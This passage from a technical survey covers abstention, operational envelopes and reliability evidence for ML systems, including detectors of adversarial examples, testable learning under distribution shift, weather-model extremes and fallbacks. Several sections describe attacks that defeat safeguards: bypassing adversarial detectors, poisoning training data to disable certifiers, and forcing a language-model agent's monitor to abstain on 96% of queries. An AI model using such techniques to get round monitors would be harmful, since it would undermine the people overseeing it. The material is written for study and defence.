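Making classifiers resist such changes proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect the altered inputs instead, assuming that they differ measurably from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors and bypassed all of them. The properties the detectors relied on were not inherent in adversarial inputs, and many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which one was in use.

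Later detectors fared little better. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, blames the way developers tested them. Most showed that their detector caught a fixed set of attacks and concluded that it would catch all attacks, including those designed to evade it. Others tested against such attacks but probably used weak ones. One detector of altered digits reportedly performed well even when the permitted change was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could substitute a different digit.

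### From detection to classification

Tramèr proved that a robust detector would solve much of the harder problem too. Take any measure of distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel. A detector, here, is a classifier that may also reject. It is robust at distance ε on an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or gives the right answer. (Without the first condition, a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.)

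One can use such a detector to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never needs to reject an input. Suppose an attacker changes x into z, at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts, its answer is right, because z is within ε of x.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts. There is at least one, namely x itself.
3. Whichever accepted input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's answer for it is right. Give that answer for z.

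The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects z whenever some input within ε/2 of z gets a different answer. The proof uses a point halfway between x and z, so it needs a distance for which such points exist, as they do for the usual distances on images.

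Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One detector for small photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The claims for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any then known, although none of their developers claimed such a breakthrough. Results backed by mathematical proof were much more consistent with the theorem. One classifier was provably robust on 39% of small photographs when each pixel could change by up to 4 levels out of 255. The theorem implies a detector with 39% robust accuracy at 8 levels, and an existing detector was provably robust on 37%.

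An efficient detector might exist without an efficient classifier, because step 2 requires a search that is intractable for a neural network. The theorem therefore does not show that detection is impossible or that the 12 claims are false. Tramèr doubts the claims because robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data rather than computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. That evidence is about current methods and could change. The theorem also covers only changes whose size obeys the triangle inequality used in step 3. The usual measure of a sticker or patch on an image, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey this inequality.

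### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary submit any input and still limit both errors and needless rejections. Their system may abstain, and it sees the whole batch of unlabeled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

Suppose a part is sound if its temperature during production stayed between two unknown limits. In the training data, all parts between 20 and 30 degrees were sound, and the nearest defective ones were at 17 and 34. The lower limit must be between 17 and 20, and the upper limit between 30 and 34. A system that abstains in those two gaps cannot be wrong about the rest, whatever an adversary submits. With more training data the gaps shrink, and genuine parts rarely fall into them.

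The batch matters when the training data contain only defective parts. The sound range could lie in any gap between two training examples. The system counts the test inputs in each gap, abstains on those in any gap that holds more than k, and answers "defective" for the others. The sound range fits inside one gap, so the system makes at most k errors.

For more general classes of rules, Goldwasser and colleagues use a procedure called Rejectron:

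1. Find a rule h in the class that fits the labelled training data.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only inputs not yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop and use h on what remains.

If h were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2, so the procedure would not have stopped. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The procedure never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects genuine new inputs.

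With n training examples and n test inputs, and ε set to the value below, accepted errors make up at most a share ε of the batch, and the procedure rejects at most a share ε of genuine inputs. Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where

ε = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ).

Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For a range with two limits, d is 2, and with 100,000 examples and δ = 1%, ε is 2.7%. For linear rules with 1,000 input variables, d is 1,001 and ε is 59%. For most neural networks, d is so large that the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. For some classes, no method can improve on the square root of d/n by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

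As with conformal prediction, the bound limits errors as a share of all inputs, not just the accepted ones. If the system accepts only 5% of the batch, a bound of 2.7% allows more than half of the accepted outputs to be wrong.

The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to the class and stays the same. If the best rule in the class errs on 1% of cases in both training and use, no method can guarantee keeping both errors and needless rejections below about 3.5%. Rejectron also relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on a given dataset, a problem that is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes.

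In the letter experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues used a much simpler version, training a model to tell test inputs from training inputs and rejecting any input that clearly looked like a test input. With a suitable threshold, this method made few errors and few needless rejections on both the capitals and the near-copies. It worked on the near-copies because they stood out as a group, even though each looked ordinary on its own.

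### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A car or a medical service cannot wait for a batch of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced a model in which genuine inputs arrive at random and an adversary may insert any number of others. Mistakes on any input count against the system, but abstentions count only on genuine inputs. The system is never told which inputs the adversary inserted.

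*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) largely settled how few mistakes and needless abstentions are possible. When the distribution of genuine inputs is known, its method keeps a score for how much the labels seen so far leave undecided. For each new input, the method calculates what the score would become if each answer were correct. If both values are large, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer with the larger value, so a mistake reduces the score to at most three quarters of what it was. The number of mistakes is limited because the score starts no higher than (1 + T)^d for T inputs and cannot fall below 1.

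| Distribution of genuine inputs | Adversary | Mistakes | Expected needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Reacts to the system | At most d log(1 + T)/log(4/3) | At most 2 |
| Unknown | Fixes its inputs in advance | About T^α | About dT^(1−α) |
| Unknown | Reacts; linear rules with p variables | About T^α + p⁵ log⁵ T | About p⁵ T^(1−α) log⁵ T |

With d = 10 and a million inputs, the bound in the first row is 480 mistakes. The bounds in the other rows leave out constant factors, and the developer picks α between 0 and 1 to trade mistakes against abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) had earlier given a guarantee for the second row, with mistakes and abstentions both growing roughly as T^(3/4). The new method can keep both near √(dT), and Blanchard and colleagues prove that for some classes no method does better by more than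 a constant factor. The third row is mainly of theoretical interest, because with ten variables and a million inputs its bounds are far above a million.

In all three rows, it is assumed that one fixed rule from the class determines every label, including those of the inserted inputs, and that abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty. The second assumption is reasonable in Blanchard and colleagues' example, a processor that guesses which branch of a program comes next and can wait instead of guessing, but it is much less reasonable for an aircraft about to land.

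### Certifying a whole sample

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) lets the system reject an entire test sample. The system receives labelled training data and unlabelled test data. With high probability, its error rate on the test distribution must be at most ε if it accepts the sample, and it must accept if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs. The suitability filter described earlier has a similar purpose, but its guarantee depends on calibration. The guarantee in this paper holds for any distribution of test inputs, but depends on assumptions about the training data and the labelling rule.

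One method compares the two datasets' averages for each variable and each product of up to k variables. If any average differs noticeably, it rejects the sample. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses that as its classifier. This works when polynomials can approximate the true rule closely enough from above and below.

The running time depends heavily on the class. For linear rules and training inputs that follow a bell curve in every direction, it grows as p^O(log 1/ε) for p variables, though this requires a faster method than comparing averages alone. For convex regions, any such method takes time exponential in p, whereas ordinary learning without distribution shift takes time exponential only in about √p.

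A trivial shift can also change the averages. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) deals with this by removing outliers, which lets its method accept samples with a moderate shift. The same technique gave the first efficient methods for rejecting individual inputs, again for well-behaved training distributions. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) speeds this up for several classes. For rules of the form "A and B, or C and not D", the exponent in the running time falls from roughly the square root of the rule's size to the square of its logarithm. For a rule with a million terms, the exponent falls from about 1,000 to a few hundred, which is still far from practical.

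*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that rejecting whole samples is no easier than rejecting individual inputs when the training distribution can be anything. Any efficient method for rejecting samples can be converted into one for rejecting individual inputs. Even for linear rules, an efficient method would solve a problem that researchers have long believed intractable. The paper also gives a way round this for linear rules, which is to let the system ask for the labels of inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test data.

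Other extensions cover new tasks. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives an efficient method for learning networks with one hidden layer, if the training inputs are bounded and well-behaved. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to systems that imitate demonstrated behaviour and must stop when their surroundings respond differently. None of these results covers a deep network trained on photographs, such as the runway detector.

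### Forcing a system to abstain

An adversary who cannot make a system err may still be able to make it abstain. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes attacks that lower a model's stated uncertainty, so that people act on wrong outputs, from attacks that raise it, so that people disregard the outputs. The second kind threatens the service's availability.

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that act on an output only if a program can prove that no small change to the input would change the output. An attacker cannot falsify such a proof but can stop the program from finding one. Tampering with 1% of the training data reduced the share of outputs with a proof by up to 95 percentage points, and existing defences against tampering had little or no effect.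 Nearly every case then goes to the fallback, which may have capacity for only a few.

*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. The monitor passes unfamiliar sensor readings to human planners, with a guaranteed limit on how often it does so, but the limit holds only for untampered data. In a test, an attacker with access to the sensor channel forced the agent to abstain on 96% of queries. The agent ordered no wrong repairs, but the planners would have had to handle almost every query.

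The paper points out that this attack is easy to notice, because an abstention rate far above the usual range across all machines is evidence of tampering. An attack that quietly changes decisions is harder to notice, but noticing this one does not restore the service. An attack on a few machines also might not raise the overall rate enough to attract attention, and fog or a faulty camera can raise it too.

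### Abstention as a pretext

A model's operator may also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly could attract regulators' attention, so the lender alters the model to report low confidence for them and sends them to a slow, demanding review.

Rabanser and colleagues prove that an operator can change a network's confidence in a chosen region without changing its outputs anywhere else. Suppose a lender does this to applications from one district, so that the model is still correct on 95% of them but reports only 60% confidence. If the lender's model abstains when confidence is below 80%, every applicant from that district goes to review. An audit of accuracy would find nothing wrong. Proof that the lender ran the model correctly would not rule out the manipulation either,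 because the false uncertainty is part of the model.

It does show up as poor calibration, and the proposed audit looks for that:

1. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, including some like those the lender might be targeting.
2. The lender runs the model on them and computes the calibration error.
3. The lender provides a zero-knowledge proof that the result comes from the deployed model and that the error is below a public limit. This is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, so the model stays secret.

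The audit can miss a large gap if few of the reference cases come from the district. If 2% do, a gap of 35 points adds only 0.7 points to the expected calibration error, which could easily stay below the limit. Checking each confidence level or group separately would make the gap much harder to hide. A failed audit does not prove intent, since models are often badly calibrated by accident. The audit also would not catch the unequal abstention described earlier, in which a model's uncertainty really is higher for some groups.

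### Whether the envelope should cover adversaries

Adversarial inputs are arguably outside any operational envelope by definition, because tests on random samples cannot show that outputs are fit to act on when someone has selected the inputs. The EASA definition of an ODD, which Dario and colleagues quote, allows any kind of restriction, so an engineer could add "nobody tampers with the images" and leave it to security staff to prevent tampering. This may well be enough for Renault's weld inspection, because outsiders cannot easily reach the camera.

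A monitor cannot check for an adversary the way it checks altitude or brightness. An altered image can pass every other check, so excluding adversarial inputs from the envelope protects nobody unless something else enforces the exclusion, such as a locked housing or cryptographically signed sensor data. When strangers supply the inputs, as they do to an image filter, nothing can enforce the exclusion, and an envelope that excludes adversaries also excludes much of the model's ordinary use.

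The first view is right about what ordinary test results support, but an envelope that does not mention adversaries is incomplete. It should list who can influence the inputs and the training data, and what prevents them from doing so. If nothing prevents them, it should also list which changes the developers allowed for, the error rate they found under those changes, and how many abstentions the fallback can handle. Tramèr cites a detector whose proof guarantees a right answer or a rejection for only 37% of small photographs, even when changes are limited to 8 levels per pixel.

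## Rare conditions missing from the test data

Even without an adversary, a test set can lack the inputs on which a model fails, because the conditions that produce them are rare. A test fleet may drive a million miles without encountering a sofa that has fallen off a truck. A test record with no failures still puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is often far too high for the intended use.

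### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 30 tests in fog with no errors, the error rate in fog could still be almost 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 error-free tests, and an envelope with the same limit for several conditions requires that many in each.

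A million miles without a failure is consistent with a true rate of up to three failures per million miles. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A vehicle that had killed nobody in a million miles could therefore have a death rate about 275 times the national rate.

The usual aviation target for failures that could destroy an aircraft is one per billion hours. Showing by testing that a system meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would need 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever someone changes the software.

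### Why testing alone cannot meet the aviation target

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, rejected two ways of avoiding this much testing. One is a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the times between failures as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolates. But software that meets the target runs for about a billion hours between failures, so nobody can collect the data needed to check the extrapolation.

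The other approach is redundancy. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that a 300,000-hour test can support. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of one program's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in ten million hours. It would again take billions of hours of testing to show that joint failures are rare enough, so independence has to be assumed.

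Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian reasoning. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the probability that a system survives another s hours after t failure-free hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a billion is about one in a million. In a later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

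### Evidence from outside the test

These arguments apply to very low failure rates and to testing alone. For less extreme targets, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

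The main reply for low rates is that engineers know something about a system before they test it. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) agree that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles, but they combine it with prior knowledge using conservative Bayesian inference. This method starts from a limited claim that engineers can defend and assumes the least favourable probabilities consistent with it.

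Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from the design and its verification, that a system fails at most once in a billion hours. If the only alternative is a fault that causes a failure every million hours, a million hours without a failure raise their confidence to 96%. If the alternative is a failure every 500 million hours, the same test leaves their confidence at 90%. How much testing their prior confidence can replace therefore depends on whether they can rule out faults that cause failures slightly too often but almost never show up in tests.

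*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that switching to Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify fewer test miles, but that knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes can. Someone then has to show that the earlier vehicles are similar enough to the new one.

Evidence accumulated during operation has the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers the same vehicle in the same city after the season changes. Its method combines evidence from before the change with weighted new evidence, so less new driving is needed. How much the old miles still count depends on a judgement about whether the new season has more or fewer dangerous combinations of conditions.

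### Estimating how much remains unseen

The rule of three bounds the total failure rate. A different calculation estimates how often a system will meet a kind of case that is absent from its records. The total probability of all such kinds is the missing mass, and the Good-Turing estimate of it is

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once.

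If we set aside one of the n observations at random, its kind is absent from the remaining n − 1 exactly when that kind appeared only once in the whole record, which has probability N₁/n. The next observation, if it comes from the same source, has almost the same chance of being of a new kind.

Suppose a fleet logs 1,000 encounters with road hazards.

| Times the kind appeared | Kinds | Encounters |
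|---|---|---|
| More than twice | 12 | 900 |
| Twice | 20 | 40 |
| Once (a sofa, a loose horse, a burst water main) | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 92 | 1,000 |

An estimated 60/1,000 = 6% of hazards will be of a new kind, give or take about one percentage point. A vehicle that meets one hazard every 1,000 miles would therefore meet a new kind about every 17,000 miles. Training the model to handle all 92 known kinds would not change this estimate, which covers only hazards of other kinds.

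A good model may handle many hazards that never appeared in its data, so the missing mass is not a failure rate. It also depends on how people categorize the hazards. If they log sofas, ladders and mattresses as "debris", many of the categories seen only once disappear and the estimate drops, although a vision model may respond quite differently to a ladder and a mattress.

### Koopman's long tail

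Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on self-driving car safety, argues that finding and fixing hazards one by one may barely improve safety if most of the risk comes from a very large number of rare hazards. Suppose two fleets each drive a billion miles and meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average, so each records about 1,000 surprises. Fixing the hazards behind those surprises would help much less in a fleet where almost every surprise had a different cause than in one where a few causes kept recurring.

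| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average sightings of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | nearly all | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | about 0 | about 990 |
| Estimated missing mass | about 0% | about 99% |

If engineers fix every kind of surprise they have seen, the first fleet will meet almost no more surprises, while the second will still meet one about every 1.01 million miles. Both fleets had the same surprise rate before the fixes, so engineers could not have predicted this difference from that rate, but they could have predicted it from the number of kinds seen only once.

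Some kinds of hazard are common and others are rare. If the frequency of the r-th most common kind is proportional to 1/r², halving the missing mass (the total probability of kinds absent from the data) takes about four times as much data. If the frequency is proportional to 1/r^1.25, it takes 32 times as much. Unseen combinations of familiar conditions add more rare kinds.

Koopman's argument is strongest against the plan of driving until no new hazards appear. It does not imply that the total risk is high. The 100,000 kinds of hazard might together cause very few accidents, and the only way to find out is to measure the total.

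### What robotaxi mileage has shown

*Driving to Safety* (Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to support claims about deaths with 95% confidence. It assumes a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Claim | Miles | Years for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than human drivers', if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 |
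| The measured death rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 400 |
| The death rate is lower than human drivers', if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 |

The first row uses the rule of three, dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The third row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven about 271 million miles with no human driver, in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even with a count this small, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 8, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Waymo also reports 841 fewer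 crashes with any injury, a reduction of 82%.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles in the first of Kalra and Paddock's standards. Waymo's figure for serious crashes also does not separate deaths from injuries. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's total through March was over 220 million miles, so the fleet was covering around 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, about nine times that of Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet, driving 8.8 billion miles would still take more than 40 years.

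Analysts cited by Quartz also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. Their safety record is therefore good evidence for an operational envelope limited to those roads, but weaker evidence for a new city with its own rare hazards. The robotaxi recalls of 2026 also showed that some hazards can remain uncontrolled even when the crash rate is low.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that a car was safe by test driving it before release. Waymo's record fits that conclusion, since much of the evidence comes from cars already in service.

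### Removing hurricanes from the training data

Researchers rarely know what a model would do in conditions that were missing from its training data, because they have no such cases to test it on. Weather forecasting is an exception because researchers have detailed records of extreme events, which they can leave out of the training data and use to test the model.

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes training FourCastNet with and without strong cyclones. FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses each prediction as input to forecast further. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for 1979 to 2015. One version left out every time at which air pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa).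 Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centre, so this removed nearly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data in total. A control version left out the same amount of data at random but kept the strong cyclones.

Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hPa. They started each forecast from 51 slightly different initial states.

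| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A quarter removed at random | About the same |
| Strong cyclones removed throughout the tropics | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones removed from one ocean basin only | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

The network trained without strong cyclones predicted that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would weaken from the start and then slowly recover to moderate strength. The usual scores did not reveal this problem, because the network predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms about as well as the other networks did.

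The last row of the table suggests that the network can transfer what it learns from one ocean to another. The network had also seen equally low pressures in many storms outside the tropics, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the physics of the storms. Heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature differences between air masses drive the others. The network needed examples of a similar process, not just similar pressures. The main limitation is that they tested only one model, an early one, because training 25 copies already took a lot of computation.

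### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026; preprint 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested existing models, without changing them, on unprecedented events in later years. They defined a record for each month and each land cell of a global grid, using data from 1979 to 2017. In 2020, observations broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind.

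Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had smaller errors, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record. The researchers infer that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The results for 2018 were similar.

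Two studies from October 2026 dispute that inference. Their main objection is that these AI models minimise squared error, so they learn to forecast the average of all plausible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates a single outcome. An average is bound to look too mild on days chosen for being extreme. Suppose the correct forecast for a day is a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the record is 40 °C. Days that break the record average 41.05 °C, so a perfect forecast of the mean is about 3 °C too low on those days. On days above 42 °C, it is about 4.75 °C too low, so the error grows with the margin over the record even though the forecast has no cap.

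Both studies therefore tested newer models that produce an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes, and compared them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined record heat in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than any member of the physics ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. The gap was smaller in measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where about half the records were hotter than any member of the AI ensembles predicted, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

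In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts at thresholds increasingly far past the old record. In two-day forecasts of heat, four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble at the record itself, and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it (based on the year-to-year variation in each place's monthly extremes). The larger gain is weak evidence of extrapolation, because only 28 observations went that far and most of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. The physics ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. On the 28 real events, WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics ensemble by a related score. The results for wind were mixed.

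The choice of reference data can also affect how models rank. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records. Only 317,268 were in both. The AI models clearly beat the physics ensemble when measured against one reconstruction, but the ranking depended on the time of day and the score when measured against the other.

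The newer models predict a tropical cyclone's path better than its strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm positions better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. It still tended to underestimate their peak winds.

The 2026 results weaken the claim that AI models generally fail beyond local records, but they do not overturn the hurricane experiment. A temperature can be a record in London and ordinary in Madrid, and a global model is trained on data from both. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) gives the example of the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, possibly because they had learned from similar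 storms elsewhere. In the hurricane experiment, Sun and colleagues removed similar storms from the training data for every region. For an operational envelope, it therefore matters more whether the training data contain the same process than whether one measured value is within its previous range.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A pass-or-fail test gives little information about failures that have not happened yet. If each case also has a score for how close it came to failing, the highest scores may indicate how bad the worst case in a much larger sample would be.

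Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to language models. For each query, they estimated p, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour, such as explaining how to make a dangerous chemical. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ.
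3. Extend the line to smaller shares and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line passes through p = 0.1% for the riskiest query in 100 and p = 1% for the riskiest in 1,000. Between these points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. Along the line, each further tenfold increase in the number of queries again multiplies −ln p by two thirds.

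| Riskiest query in | −ln p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. In a smaller but more realistic test that sampled complete answers, errors were a factor of about 1.5.

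Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect the straight line, but only far enough into the tail, and the ten highest scores may not be that far out. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Even when they do, it can miss a rare kind of query that always causes harm. If one query in 100,000 is of this kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, and in that case the ten highest scores give no sign of the problem. Extrapolation is therefore useful for more extreme versions of known problems, much as the weather models coped with more extreme versions of familiar weather.

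Even if risky queries are rare, a model that receives enough queries will probably encounter one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same theory to forecast the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds a given risk level. If a share q of all queries exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is one in a million and n is one million, the chance is 63%.

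### When the monitor has not seen the condition either

Abstention can help with an unseen condition only if the input, the output or the model's internal values look unusual. Some cases in the hurricane experiment meet this requirement, but others may not.

Some forecasts began a day after the storm's pressure had dropped below 988 hPa. Their starting data contained a lower tropical pressure than any in the training data, so a simple range check would have rejected them. The check would have to be specific to the tropics, because storms elsewhere often reach such pressures. Other forecasts began a day before the storm crossed that limit, when its pressure was still within the training range, so the same check would have accepted them. Their predicted pressures later dipped slightly below 988 hPa, and a strict limit on the output might have caught some of them.

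Disagreement among forecasts, a common sign of uncertainty, would have been a poor warning for Hurricane Lee because every forecast from the network trained without strong cyclones showed the storm weakening at first. More training data may not make an ensemble's spread reliable. *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI ensemble still differed from the correct distribution of outcomes when trained on twice as much data as ERA5 provides.

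A developer can extend the Good-Turing argument to estimate how often new kinds of hazard will get past a monitor. For each of the 60 hazards that the fleet met only once, the developer builds the monitor without that hazard and checks whether the monitor rejects it. If 45 are rejected and 15 accepted, about 15/1,000 = 1.5% of future hazards will be new and get past the monitor, out of the 6% that are new. If the model, also trained without the hazard being tested, handles five of the 15 correctly, about 1% of future hazards will be new, accepted and handled wrongly. Like the original estimate, this holds only while hazards keep coming from the same source, so a move to another city would require a new log.

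A system can also abstain for lack of evidence, without any sign that the model is wrong. A developer might exclude every named condition with fewer than 300 error-free tests. This rule needs no examples of failure and no detector of unfamiliar inputs, but somebody has to name each condition first, and a sensor has to detect it. If nobody has named a hazard and the monitor doesn't flag it as unusual, the system will not abstain, and the hazard will show up only in the total failure rate once the system is in service.

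## Fallbacks, human review and changes to the envelope in service

When a monitor rejects a case, the outcome depends on the fallback. Abstaining is safe only if the fallback works in the conditions that caused the abstention and can handle all the cases that reach it at the same time.

### What can take over from a model

One fallback is a simpler controller that engineers can verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a design in which a complex controller runs the machine until the machine is about to enter a state from which the simple controller could not recover. A monitor then hands control to the simple controller. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747.

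The monitor has to hand over early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) has a fallback that brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. The car covers 9 metres during the delay and 17.9²/(2 × 4) ≈ 40 metres while braking, so the monitor has to recognise an obstacle at least 49 metres away. If it does so only at 30 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, but a test that counts rejected cases would still record a success.

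Another option is to stop. Vehicle engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that makes a crash less likely. How safe it is depends on where the car stops and what is around it. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side collision, but here it caused further injury.

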